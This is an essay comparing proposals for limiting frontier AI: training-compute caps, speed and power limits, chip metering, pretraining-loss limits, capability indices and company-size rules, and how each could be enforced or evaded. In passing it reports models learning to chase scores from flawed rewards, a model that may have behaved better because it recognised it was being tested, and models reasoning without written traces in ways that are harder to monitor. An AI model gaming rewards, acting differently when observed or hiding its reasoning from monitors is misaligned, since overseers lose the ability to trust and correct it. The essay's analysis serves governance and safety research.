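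Nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, so Scher and colleagues chose $10^{24}$ FLOP, slightly below the compute used for models they consider safe, such as DeepSeek-V3 at about $3 \times 10^{24}$. A post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake hard. The gap is also meant to allow for better algorithms, since the institute imagines an agreement taking effect one to two years later. But if the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, the slower of the rates the institute mentions, the gap to DeepSeek-V3 closes in a year.

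*Taking control* (2023) had already recommended a global cap of $10^{24}$ FLOP, which it described as about the size of ChatGPT. Models of that size have become much more capable since then.

By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than $10^{24}$ FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. Scher and colleagues accept that no treaty could stop people from using these models, so they limit further training of them to $10^{23}$ FLOP. This limit would have prohibited the reinforcement learning that turned DeepSeek's base model into R1-Zero, which took about $6.6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP.

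Aguirre chose $10^{27}$ FLOP because it was more than anyone had used to train a model at the time. The cap is a backstop against superintelligence, and Aguirre concedes that only a quite low compute limit would prevent serious disruption from less extreme systems. For those, the essay relies on strict legal liability, with an exemption for developers who stay at or below a tenth of the caps. If David Sacks was right in November 2026 that leading models use around $10^{27}$ FLOP, the frontier has already reached the cap.

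Aguirre also counts an unusually wide range of computation. The total includes data preparation, training, the training of any teacher model, and the computation behind the final answer. The distilled student described earlier, with $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP of its own training, would count as at least $1.43 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. But the total excludes trial models that people decide to discard, so it leaves out much of the research behind a model.

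Al Ramiah and colleagues mention $10^{25}$ FLOP as an example of a ceiling that triggers closer scrutiny when a developer crosses it, but they don't argue for that figure. Koopmanschap and Barten, however, list it as a prohibition. Al Ramiah and colleagues give more detail on how to revise a limit. An expert panel would track scores on a broad set of tests and lower the limit whenever a model reached a known score with less compute. For example, if a score that once took $10^{25}$ FLOP now took $5 \times 10^{24}$, the panel could halve the limit.

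*A Narrow Path* aims to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. A fixed cap of $10^{27}$ FLOP could not do that by itself. If the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold every year, then after 20 years $3 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP would be enough for what takes $10^{27}$ FLOP today. A single H100 can do that much computation in about 12 minutes. The trend is unlikely to last that long, but a few years of it would weaken the cap considerably.

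### Why limit speed as well as the total

A limit on total FLOP gives inspectors little time if a developer can exceed it within days. A speed limit makes the attempt slower. At $10^{20}$ FLOP/s, reaching $10^{27}$ FLOP takes

$$\frac{10^{27}\ \text{FLOP}}{10^{20}\ \text{FLOP/s}} = 10^7\ \text{s} \approx 116\ \text{days}$$

At the $10^{19}$ FLOP/s in *A Narrow Path*, it takes more than three years. Scher and colleagues apply the same reasoning to unmonitored hardware, estimating that 16 H100s running efficiently at 8-bit precision need about a week to reach $10^{22}$ FLOP and two years to reach $10^{24}$. At the 400 trillion useful FLOP/s per chip assumed earlier, the same 16 chips would take five years to reach $10^{24}$.

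Aguirre's speed limit is meant instead to keep AI systems from thinking too fast for anyone to supervise. It applies to systems in use, not to training, so the 116 days would delay training only if a training cluster had to obey the same limit. Aguirre compares someone overseeing such fast systems to a chief executive whose staff all work a hundred times faster than the executive does.

The proposed limit seems far too high for that. A model with a trillion active parameters uses about $2 \times 10^{12}$ FLOP per token, so $10^{20}$ FLOP/s could produce 50 million tokens a second, enough for a million copies writing 50 tokens a second each. Estimates of the brain's computing speed range from $10^{15}$ to $10^{22}$ FLOP/s, so the limit would allow 100,000 human-level minds at the low estimate and less than one at the high estimate.

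### Putting the limit in the hardware

Scher and colleagues would require every cluster larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, to be in a declared facility within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Inspectors would check that the chips were used only to run existing models or for approved training, and would track new chips from the factory to the facility.

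The draft counts either the operations actually performed or the equivalent number at 16-bit precision, whichever is higher. Switching to 8-bit arithmetic therefore doesn't lower a developer's count, because each 8-bit operation still counts as one.

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose building limits into chips. Their licensing scheme would give each chip an allowance of FLOP. When the allowance ran out, the chip would stop or slow down until an authority renewed the licence. An H100 with an allowance of $10^{21}$ FLOP would last 29 days at the speed assumed earlier. But a thousand such chips could do $10^{24}$ FLOP in that time, so a limit on each chip doesn't limit a training run unless someone adds up the totals. One design would have chips attach a running count to each intermediate result they pass on, so that the finished model would carry a record of all the computation used to produce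 it.

NVIDIA's H100 already counts its own operations, but the counters are meant for debugging and would not withstand a determined attempt to falsify them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Al Ramiah and colleagues think licences enforced by ordinary chip software could arrive within a year, but would be less secure.

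Another proposal is to limit how many chips can work together. Such a limit is becoming less useful, because Google DeepMind has shown that large training runs can achieve similar results with about a hundredth of the usual communication between chips. Governments could also set a production quota, like the annual quotas that the US Drug Enforcement Administration sets for controlled drugs. A quota would slow the growth of the world's computing power, but it wouldn't stop one company from buying enough chips for a prohibited run.

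### Electricity as evidence

Power use can show that a facility exists and roughly how large it is. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, which they equate to 10,000 H100s. (At the 1.4 kilowatts per chip assumed earlier, 10,000 chips would draw 14 megawatts.) The 10-megawatt threshold comes from a single study, in which an image classifier found every data centre above that size and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may well be able to detect data centres that this classifier missed.

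Electricity records are of limited help in identifying AI data centres, because aluminium smelters and cryptocurrency mines also draw a high, steady load. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines. Ansari points out that outsiders also can't tell AI training from climate simulation by power use. No published study gives the rate of false alarms.

Adding network traffic and chip activity to power data helps. Software that combines all three has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, though only where operators cooperated. Even that accuracy would produce many false alarms if violations were rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 facilities are doing prohibited training, and the software classifies 95% of each group correctly. It would flag 19 of the 20 facilities in violation and 49 of the 980 others, so nearly three-quarters of the resulting inspections would find no violation. That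 error rate may be acceptable for deciding where to send inspectors, but a flag would be poor grounds for sanctions.

### What satellites can and cannot support

A site with 10,000 H100s, each doing $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful FLOP/s, does $4 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP every second. The table shows how long the site would take to reach each proposed limit.

| Cap | Time to reach it with 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|
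| $10^{24}$ FLOP | 3 days |
| $10^{25}$ FLOP | 29 days |
| $10^{26}$ FLOP | 290 days |
| $10^{27}$ FLOP | 8 years |

Satellites could therefore help greatly in enforcing a cap of $10^{27}$ FLOP, because a site too small for them to find would need years to exceed it. If inspectors relied on satellites alone and wanted every undetected site to need at least a year to exceed the cap, the cap could not be lower than about $1.3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. Satellites would help little with a cap of $10^{24}$ FLOP, because inspectors would have to find every group of about 80 chips to meet the same one-year standard. Such a group draws roughly 0.1 megawatts, as much as a mid-sized business, and there are millions of businesses that size.

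Enforcing a low cap requires other evidence, such as sales records, declarations, inspections and whistleblowers. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding unknown sites is the first part of enforcement to fail as the cap falls. Tracking new chips is less likely to fail because so few companies can make them. Only one firm sells the most advanced lithography machines, and three make the high-speed memory that AI chips need. Chips sold before tracking begins are harder to account for. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million AI chips, of which researchers could link 15.7 million to the company that owned them.

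Koopmanschap and Barten think that if a state were actively hiding its data centres, nobody could rule out an undeclared one as large as 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. A site with 100,000 would be difficult to keep secret, but it could do $10^{26}$ FLOP in a month.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute admits that its 16-chip limit probably can't be monitored reliably. It gave ease of monitoring little weight when choosing the numbers because it considered a cap that was too high more dangerous than one that was hard to enforce. That choice is coherent, but a treaty may not last long if its members can't check on each other.

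### Limiting the power itself

None of the four proposals sets its cap in watts. A power cap would also limit processing speed. At the efficiency assumed earlier, $10^{19}$ FLOP/s takes 35 megawatts and $10^{20}$ takes 350. Inspectors could check power use at the substation without seeing any code or data. But like an energy cap, a power cap would allow more computation as chips became more efficient, and it would apply equally to data centres doing other work, such as weather forecasting.

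A ban on new data centres would be similar to a limit on electric power. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour of ControlAI describe such a ban in the United States as one of two policies that have emerged in response to the risks of AI. They oppose it because it doesn't address those risks directly and someone could still build dangerous AI.

A construction ban wouldn't prevent any particular model from being trained, because it would leave existing sites running, and an existing 300-megawatt site can do $10^{26}$ FLOP in two weeks. A ban could still gain time by slowing American research, which depends on a growing supply of compute.

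### Cost and sovereignty

A cap of $10^{24}$ FLOP would prohibit training runs costing more than about $1.4 million at the prices assumed earlier, a tiny fraction of what leading developers spend. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the cap would deprive the world of useful AI and hurt industry and financial markets. They reply that people could keep using existing models, that developers of medical tools or self-driving cars could get exemptions, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify these losses. The last reply is the most important, but it will persuade only people who accept something like that probability.

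The rules for runs below the cap may cause as much resentment as the cap itself. Any run above $10^{22}$ FLOP, which costs about $14,000, would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. They would check the training code against a list of permitted methods, and either country could refuse. A university in Brazil would need the consent of two foreign governments for such a run. Brazil would have a vote on the treaty's executive council only if the United States and China agreed to admit it.

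Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the inspectors who already monitor more than 700 nuclear facilities worldwide and the Cold War arms treaties that allowed hundreds of visits to military sites. They accept that governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers, but argue that the present course is worse because a superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control. Their case is stronger against the worry about tyranny than against the worry about sovereignty, since nuclear inspectors don't need to visit thousands of ordinary laboratories or approve each experiment.

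Aguirre's plan is much less intrusive, largely because its cap is a thousand times higher. National governments would enforce it, a handful of chip companies would implement most of it, and the chips would report how much they had computed without revealing data or models. Better algorithms keep forcing compute limits lower, which makes them more intrusive.

### When algorithms improve under a cap

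Scher and colleagues would ban much of the research into better algorithms because they see such algorithms as a serious threat to their treaty. They give three reasons. First, steady progress would eventually make ordinary consumer computers dangerous, and monitoring those would be wrong even if it were feasible. Second, progress also comes in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer design alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years' worth of gains at once. Third, a method unlike today's deep learning might need very little compute.

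A commenter on the institute's post thinks superintelligence might be possible with $10^{20}$ FLOP, which takes about 27 hours on one H100. No compute cap could prevent that, so the commenter argues for plans that don't depend on enforcing a cap.

The research ban would cover methods for building more capable general models, while allowing work on narrow systems such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues think the ban is enforceable because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the research. Governments would interview these people and protect whistleblowers. Inspectors would also check medium-sized training runs for unapproved methods, which would suggest that someone had done forbidden research.

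I find the limit on research the weakest part of the plan. Chips are heavy and expensive, and they come from a few factories, whereas two researchers can share an idea in conversation. AI systems also now do a growing share of AI research, so the number of skilled people is becoming a poorer guide to who could make the next discovery. Still, I agree that a compute cap without some limit on research would become steadily less effective.

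### Budgets for shares of compute

Another approach is to limit the compute that companies use for research, without banning any topic. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to help develop ways to slow the automation of AI research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, responded with several proposals, including minimum shares of each company's compute for certain uses. A company might have to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, which would leave at most 5% for everything else.

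The company would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the 25% safety share, so that auditors wouldn't have to judge whether the research concerned safety. If the company used that share to improve its models, its rivals could use the improvements too.

In November, two of the same authors, Dean and Larsen, reversed this by setting a maximum share of compute for research that makes models more capable. In their illustration of a company without a limit, such research takes 66% of all compute, of which 64 points are research and development and two are customer conversations that the company later uses for training. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" by a year. They use the term for a period in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that humans lose control of the progress.

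Two rough calculations suggest that a delay of a year is plausible. Cutting the share of a company's compute used for research from 66% to 15% reduces its research compute by a factor of 4.4. In Tadepalli's model of software progress, this roughly halves the speed of progress if the amount of labour is unchanged. An intelligence explosion that was a year away would be delayed by nearly a year, but one that was three months away would be delayed by only three months.

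If a company's total compute grows fourfold a year, as Josh You estimates for Anthropic's compute spending, 15% of the total will exceed what 66% was at the start after about 13 months. A cap set as a share of total compute rises with the total, so this one would put research compute roughly a year behind where it would have been, without stopping its growth. Some of the compute moved to customers would also earn money that the company could spend on more chips.

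All of this depends on honest accounts. Dean and Larsen suggest a disclosure every two weeks, checked by an outside auditor. It would describe perhaps 30 projects drawn at random from the research that the company says doesn't improve capabilities, with larger projects more likely to be drawn. If a company had misclassified 10% of that compute, the sample would include at least one misclassified project 96% of the time. If it had misclassified 1%, the chance would be only 26%. Readers would still have to recognise from the description that a project was misclassified.

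Dean and Larsen don't think a year's delay would be enough to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use the time to agree on something more durable, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's treaty. Lifland and colleagues also propose that the government measure the capabilities of the companies' best models and tighten or relax the shares accordingly, because the right percentage depends on how much progress each hour of research compute produces.

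## Loss, capability scores and company size as alternatives

Limits on research compute and training compute both apply to what a developer puts into its models. Lawmakers could instead look at how well a model predicts text, how it scores on tests, or how large its developer is. A good measure would track capability, be known before training ends, be open to outside checks, and be hard to keep low without weakening the model. Developers know training compute in advance and cloud companies can confirm it, but better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of capability, as Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models confirmed.

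### What pretraining loss measures

At each point in a text, a language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Pretraining loss is calculated from $p_i$, the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over $n$ tokens the model has not seen before:

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i$$

A model that always gives the right token a probability of 50% has a loss $L$ of $\ln 2$, or 0.69. Perplexity is $e^L$, which is 2 for this model, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Loss and "log-perplexity" are therefore the same number. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) describes pretraining as building a compressor, because a good predictor can be used to store text in fewer bits. A token with a probability of one half needs one bit, and one with a probability of one eighth needs three.

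overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) summarizes the post by Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, which gave the company's own figures. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms per token, GPT-3.5 typically gave the right token a probability of 37%, and the model at 0.76 gave it 47%.

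Loss has some advantages over test scores. It does not hit a ceiling as test scores do, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. Kaplan adds that they can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Letting the model reason at length does not lower its loss, so the figure doesn't depend on how much inference compute the testers can use.

### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

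Pachocki proposed on 22 November 2026 that developers agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". They would promise not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone, such as a replacement for monitoring a model's chain of thought. Then they would set the next limit. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the main passage, in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. This uncertainty is the best argument for using loss, since nobody can write a test for an unforeseen ability.

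The window could arrive soon. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for 13 models tested on the company's own codebase. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. OpenAI's unreleased November model had a loss of 0.732, according to 机器之心. From that level, loss would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in four at the new rate. At the old rate, reaching those levels would take about a year and a half and nearly two and a half years. Companies that want a limit in this window may have only a few months to agree on one.

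The sevenfold figure is uncertain, and 机器之心 gives METR's range as roughly fourfold to tenfold. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI admits its held-out sample is small and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is a measurement artifact. Anthropic's curve makes an artifact less likely. On Anthropic's own scale, loss stayed at 0.279 from mid-2024 to early 2025, then fell from 0.250 in April 2026 to 0.225 for an internal model in November.

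A harder problem for the proposal is that OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, before 2026, while its models improved greatly.

### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. He agrees that loss is an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. One is that it misses whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning. 机器之心 reports the figures he used, which combine OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal capability index:

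| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5, although all three had a loss of about 0.279.

The comparison is slightly unfair as a test of loss, because GPT-4.5 never had o3's training in reasoning and might have scored much higher with it. Loss seems to measure how good a foundation a model provides for further training. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan as saying that loss tends to give a lower bound on capability but not an upper one. A government setting a safety limit needs an upper bound.

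Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates how much progress would continue under a limit on loss. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, capability scores at a fixed loss rose 52% as fast as scores at the open frontier, with an uncertainty range of 35% to 75%. If that also holds for the leading companies, a limit on loss could at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov acknowledges that it may not hold, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would work harder on everything else.

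Kaplan also objects that developers could easily make their loss look worse. They could change how they shrink each training update near the end of pretraining, add other training goals, or switch to text diffusion, which refines a whole passage instead of predicting one token at a time. They could also leave the test text in a format the model isn't used to. These changes wouldn't necessarily weaken the model after reinforcement learning, and customers don't pay for low loss. Lowering a capability score is harder, because the developer has to sell a worse product or lie to its evaluators.

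He also fears that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards small base models with very heavy reinforcement learning, which he considers more dangerous. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a badly designed reward in even one can teach a model to chase scores. He offers some evidence from four Claude models that went through this later training together. On an automated audit of misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, scores fell from 3.19 for the smallest model to 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67 as the base models got stronger.

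The evidence covers only four models, and Kaplan calls it preliminary. The best-scoring model, Fable 5.2, was also the most likely to recognize that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better because it was being observed. OpenAI, by contrast, worries that models with lower loss can do more work without writing down their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts that this happens but thinks stronger base models will also make better monitors. Neither company has shown which danger is greater. Anthropic's voluntary slowdown, announced on 30 November, also applies to pretraining, which it delays by at least six weeks for the next frontier model.

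The two companies disagree less than the exchange suggests, because Pachocki never proposed using loss alone. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index for finished models, tests of whether a model can evade its monitors, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research and how often people are still involved.

### Checking a loss figure from outside

Companies would also have to agree on how to measure loss before they could share a limit. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Each token is then easier to predict, so Anthropic's loss per token is lower and its models look closer to any fixed limit than they are.

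This gives developers another easy way to stay under a limit. If OpenAI changed its tokenizer so that the same text made 5% fewer tokens, and the model predicted the text equally well, a loss of 0.732 would become 0.771. That increase would offset three months of progress at the 2026 rate. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this problem, but an outside evaluator would still need access to the base model before reinforcement learning and text that no developer had trained on. Cloud companies can't supply either from their billing records, so loss is much harder to check than compute.

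### How a capability index works

A capability index measures the finished model. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online guide, explains that the index uses the method of Ho and colleagues described earlier and can score a model that has taken only some of the tests. Suppose one model scores 73% on its only test, of difficulty 140, and another scores 50% on its only test, of difficulty 150. If the S-shaped curve has a steepness of 0.1 per point, both models get an ability of 150, even though they took different tests.

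The method becomes unreliable when the tests are too easy. On the test of difficulty 140, a score of 99% implies an ability of 186 and a score of 99.5% implies 193. If the test has 200 questions, those scores differ by one question. The seven-point gap in implied ability is as large as the one between Fable 5.2 and the strongest model Anthropic was using internally in November 2026. Testers therefore need a steady supply of harder tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

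Even well-measured scores are too imprecise for a sharp legal line. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.2 Pro a score of 155.07, with a range of 153.04 to 157.24, and GPT-5.3 Codex 156.22, with a range of 153.70 to 159.65. A threshold of 155 would fall inside both ranges. Scores also depend on the choice of tests. o3 scores 147.06 on Epoch AI's public index and 149 on Anthropic's, which is just outside Epoch AI's range for the model. *Epoch AI*, a page from the same online guide, warns that the two are not directly comparable, because Anthropic uses hundreds of tests, most of them internal. Outsiders can't recalculate a score that depends on internal tests.

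Scores also arrive late, because a model has to exist before anyone can test it. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) evaluates six ways of predicting agents' test scores, some directly from compute or release date and some through an intermediate measure of general ability. Such forecasts could help a regulator plan, but a law that imposed duties based on a score predicted from compute would in effect be using a compute threshold, with the same blind spots.

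Capability scores depend heavily on the test set-up. The UK's AI Security Institute found that a bigger token allowance raised the best models' time horizon on hacking tasks from two hours to 14. In its own comparison, Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configurations and OpenAI's models in their public ones, so Fable 5.2's three-point lead over GPT-6.2 Astra may partly reflect the set-up. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on other measures but not on a coding test that allowed five attempts and no outside tools. One explanation it suggests is that developers' recent training had not focused on working under such tight constraints.

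A high score can also exaggerate what a model does in practice. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, looked at estimates that convert capability scores into the length of task a model can complete 80% of the time. These estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI found in its own research work and 41 times as long as Google found. A regulator interested in one particular danger would do better to test for it directly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes an exercise in which novices work through a simulation of key steps in a biological attack, some with the model and some without. The difference in success rates between the two groups is close to what a biosecurity official wants to know, but measuring it takes many people and a lot of time. Open Philanthropy warned in a call for research proposals that capability evaluations were not on track to play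 the role that governments and companies expected of them.

### Regulating the company

In California and New York, a developer has the full duties only if it passes both a revenue threshold and a compute threshold. A law could drop the compute condition and cover every AI developer above a certain revenue or research budget. Regulators would then not have to count compute per model, which requires deciding whether a student model's total includes its teacher's training and when one version of a model becomes the next. The law would also cover models that a company uses internally and never releases. Many of the duties, such as preventing theft and supervising the AI agents that do research, already concern the whole company.

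Revenue and spending are easy to establish before a training run, and auditors already check them. A better algorithm doesn't reduce a company's revenue the way it reduces the compute needed for training. But company size is a poor measure of capability. A retailer may spend a billion dollars on AI that recommends products, while a startup that raises $300 million could spend $140 million of it on a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP before earning anything. The startup would be exempt under a test of $500 million in revenue or $1 billion in research spending, the figures in Anthropic's federal proposal.

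This gap widens as training gets cheaper. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, that $140 million run costs well under $1 million after three years, which thousands of small companies could afford. A rule based on company size would probably cover the first company to reach a dangerous ability but not the many that reach it later. It would also miss a small group that releases a capable model for free. Large companies could try to split into smaller ones, so the law would have to combine the accounts of firms under common control.

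A company's accounts show how much it spends on AI but not how fast its research is moving. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they divide their compute. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish how they divide their compute where misreporting has consequences, first in the safety framework that California requires and later in financial disclosures. The evasions that worry them most include research run on computers outside the company's records and research recorded in the wrong category.

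In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) observe that if everything a company does counted as capabilities work, the company could not relabel capabilities work as something else. They would still exclude some safety and product work so that companies can use their remaining compute for it. They would rather count harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds up AI.

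Outsiders need extensive access to check such figures. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR's assessment of Anthropic drew on about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with employees. Anthropic said it redacted parts of METR's report to avoid helping competitors. Because of the redactions, readers have to trust METR's judgement, though that is still better than having to trust Anthropic's.

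### Combining a cheap filter with later tests

Most of these measures would work better together, but their order matters because the first test determines which models take the second. Suppose a developer trains a student model with $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, using a stronger model as the teacher. The student's capability score is 168 on a quick automated test and 178 on a thorough test with skilled testers and a large token budget. The law imposes duties on models that score at least 175 on the thorough test.

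| Who takes the thorough test | What happens to this model |
|---|---|
| Models above $10^{25}$ FLOP | Missed, because nobody tests it |
| Models scoring 175 or more on the quick test | Missed, because it scores 168 |
| Models scoring 160 or more on the quick test | Caught at 178 |
| Models from developers earning over $500 million | Caught if the developer is large enough |

If the developer had built an equally capable model without a teacher, using $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, the compute filter would have caught it. The quick test with a pass mark of 175 would still have missed it, because quick tests miss models whose abilities take effort to bring out. Compute filters miss efficient developers, so a law that imposed duties only on models with both high compute and a high score would exempt the student whichever criterion was checked first, even after a regulator had measured its score at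 178.

A low pass mark on the quick test costs more, though perhaps not much more. In the earlier example of 1,000 new models a year, thorough tests cost $1 million each, so testing the 50 models selected by a compute filter cost $50 million and could miss six of the ten dangerous ones. If a quick test costs $10,000 per model and flags 60 models for thorough testing, the total is $70 million, and every model gets at least the quick test.

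A low compute floor could exempt the smallest projects. A floor of $10^{23}$ FLOP, the lower of the two European thresholds, would exempt runs costing less than about $140,000 and still include the student model. If the compute needed to train that model fell sixfold each year, developers could build it below the floor in just under two years, so the floor would have to fall as well. A regulator should also be able to test a model that no filter selects, much as the European Commission can designate a capable model below its compute threshold.

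Testing a finished model comes too late if the company is already using it to build the next one. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the five elements that Anthropic's chief executive wants in federal law, including testing, evaluators with the same access as employees, and a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Under a related proposal that Faisal describes, companies would wait a set number of days after training before using a new frontier model for AI research. Evaluators could use loss during pretraining to see that a strong model was coming, and then test it during the waiting period. A few days would be enough for automated tests, but probably not for a trial that has to recruit novices and watch them work.
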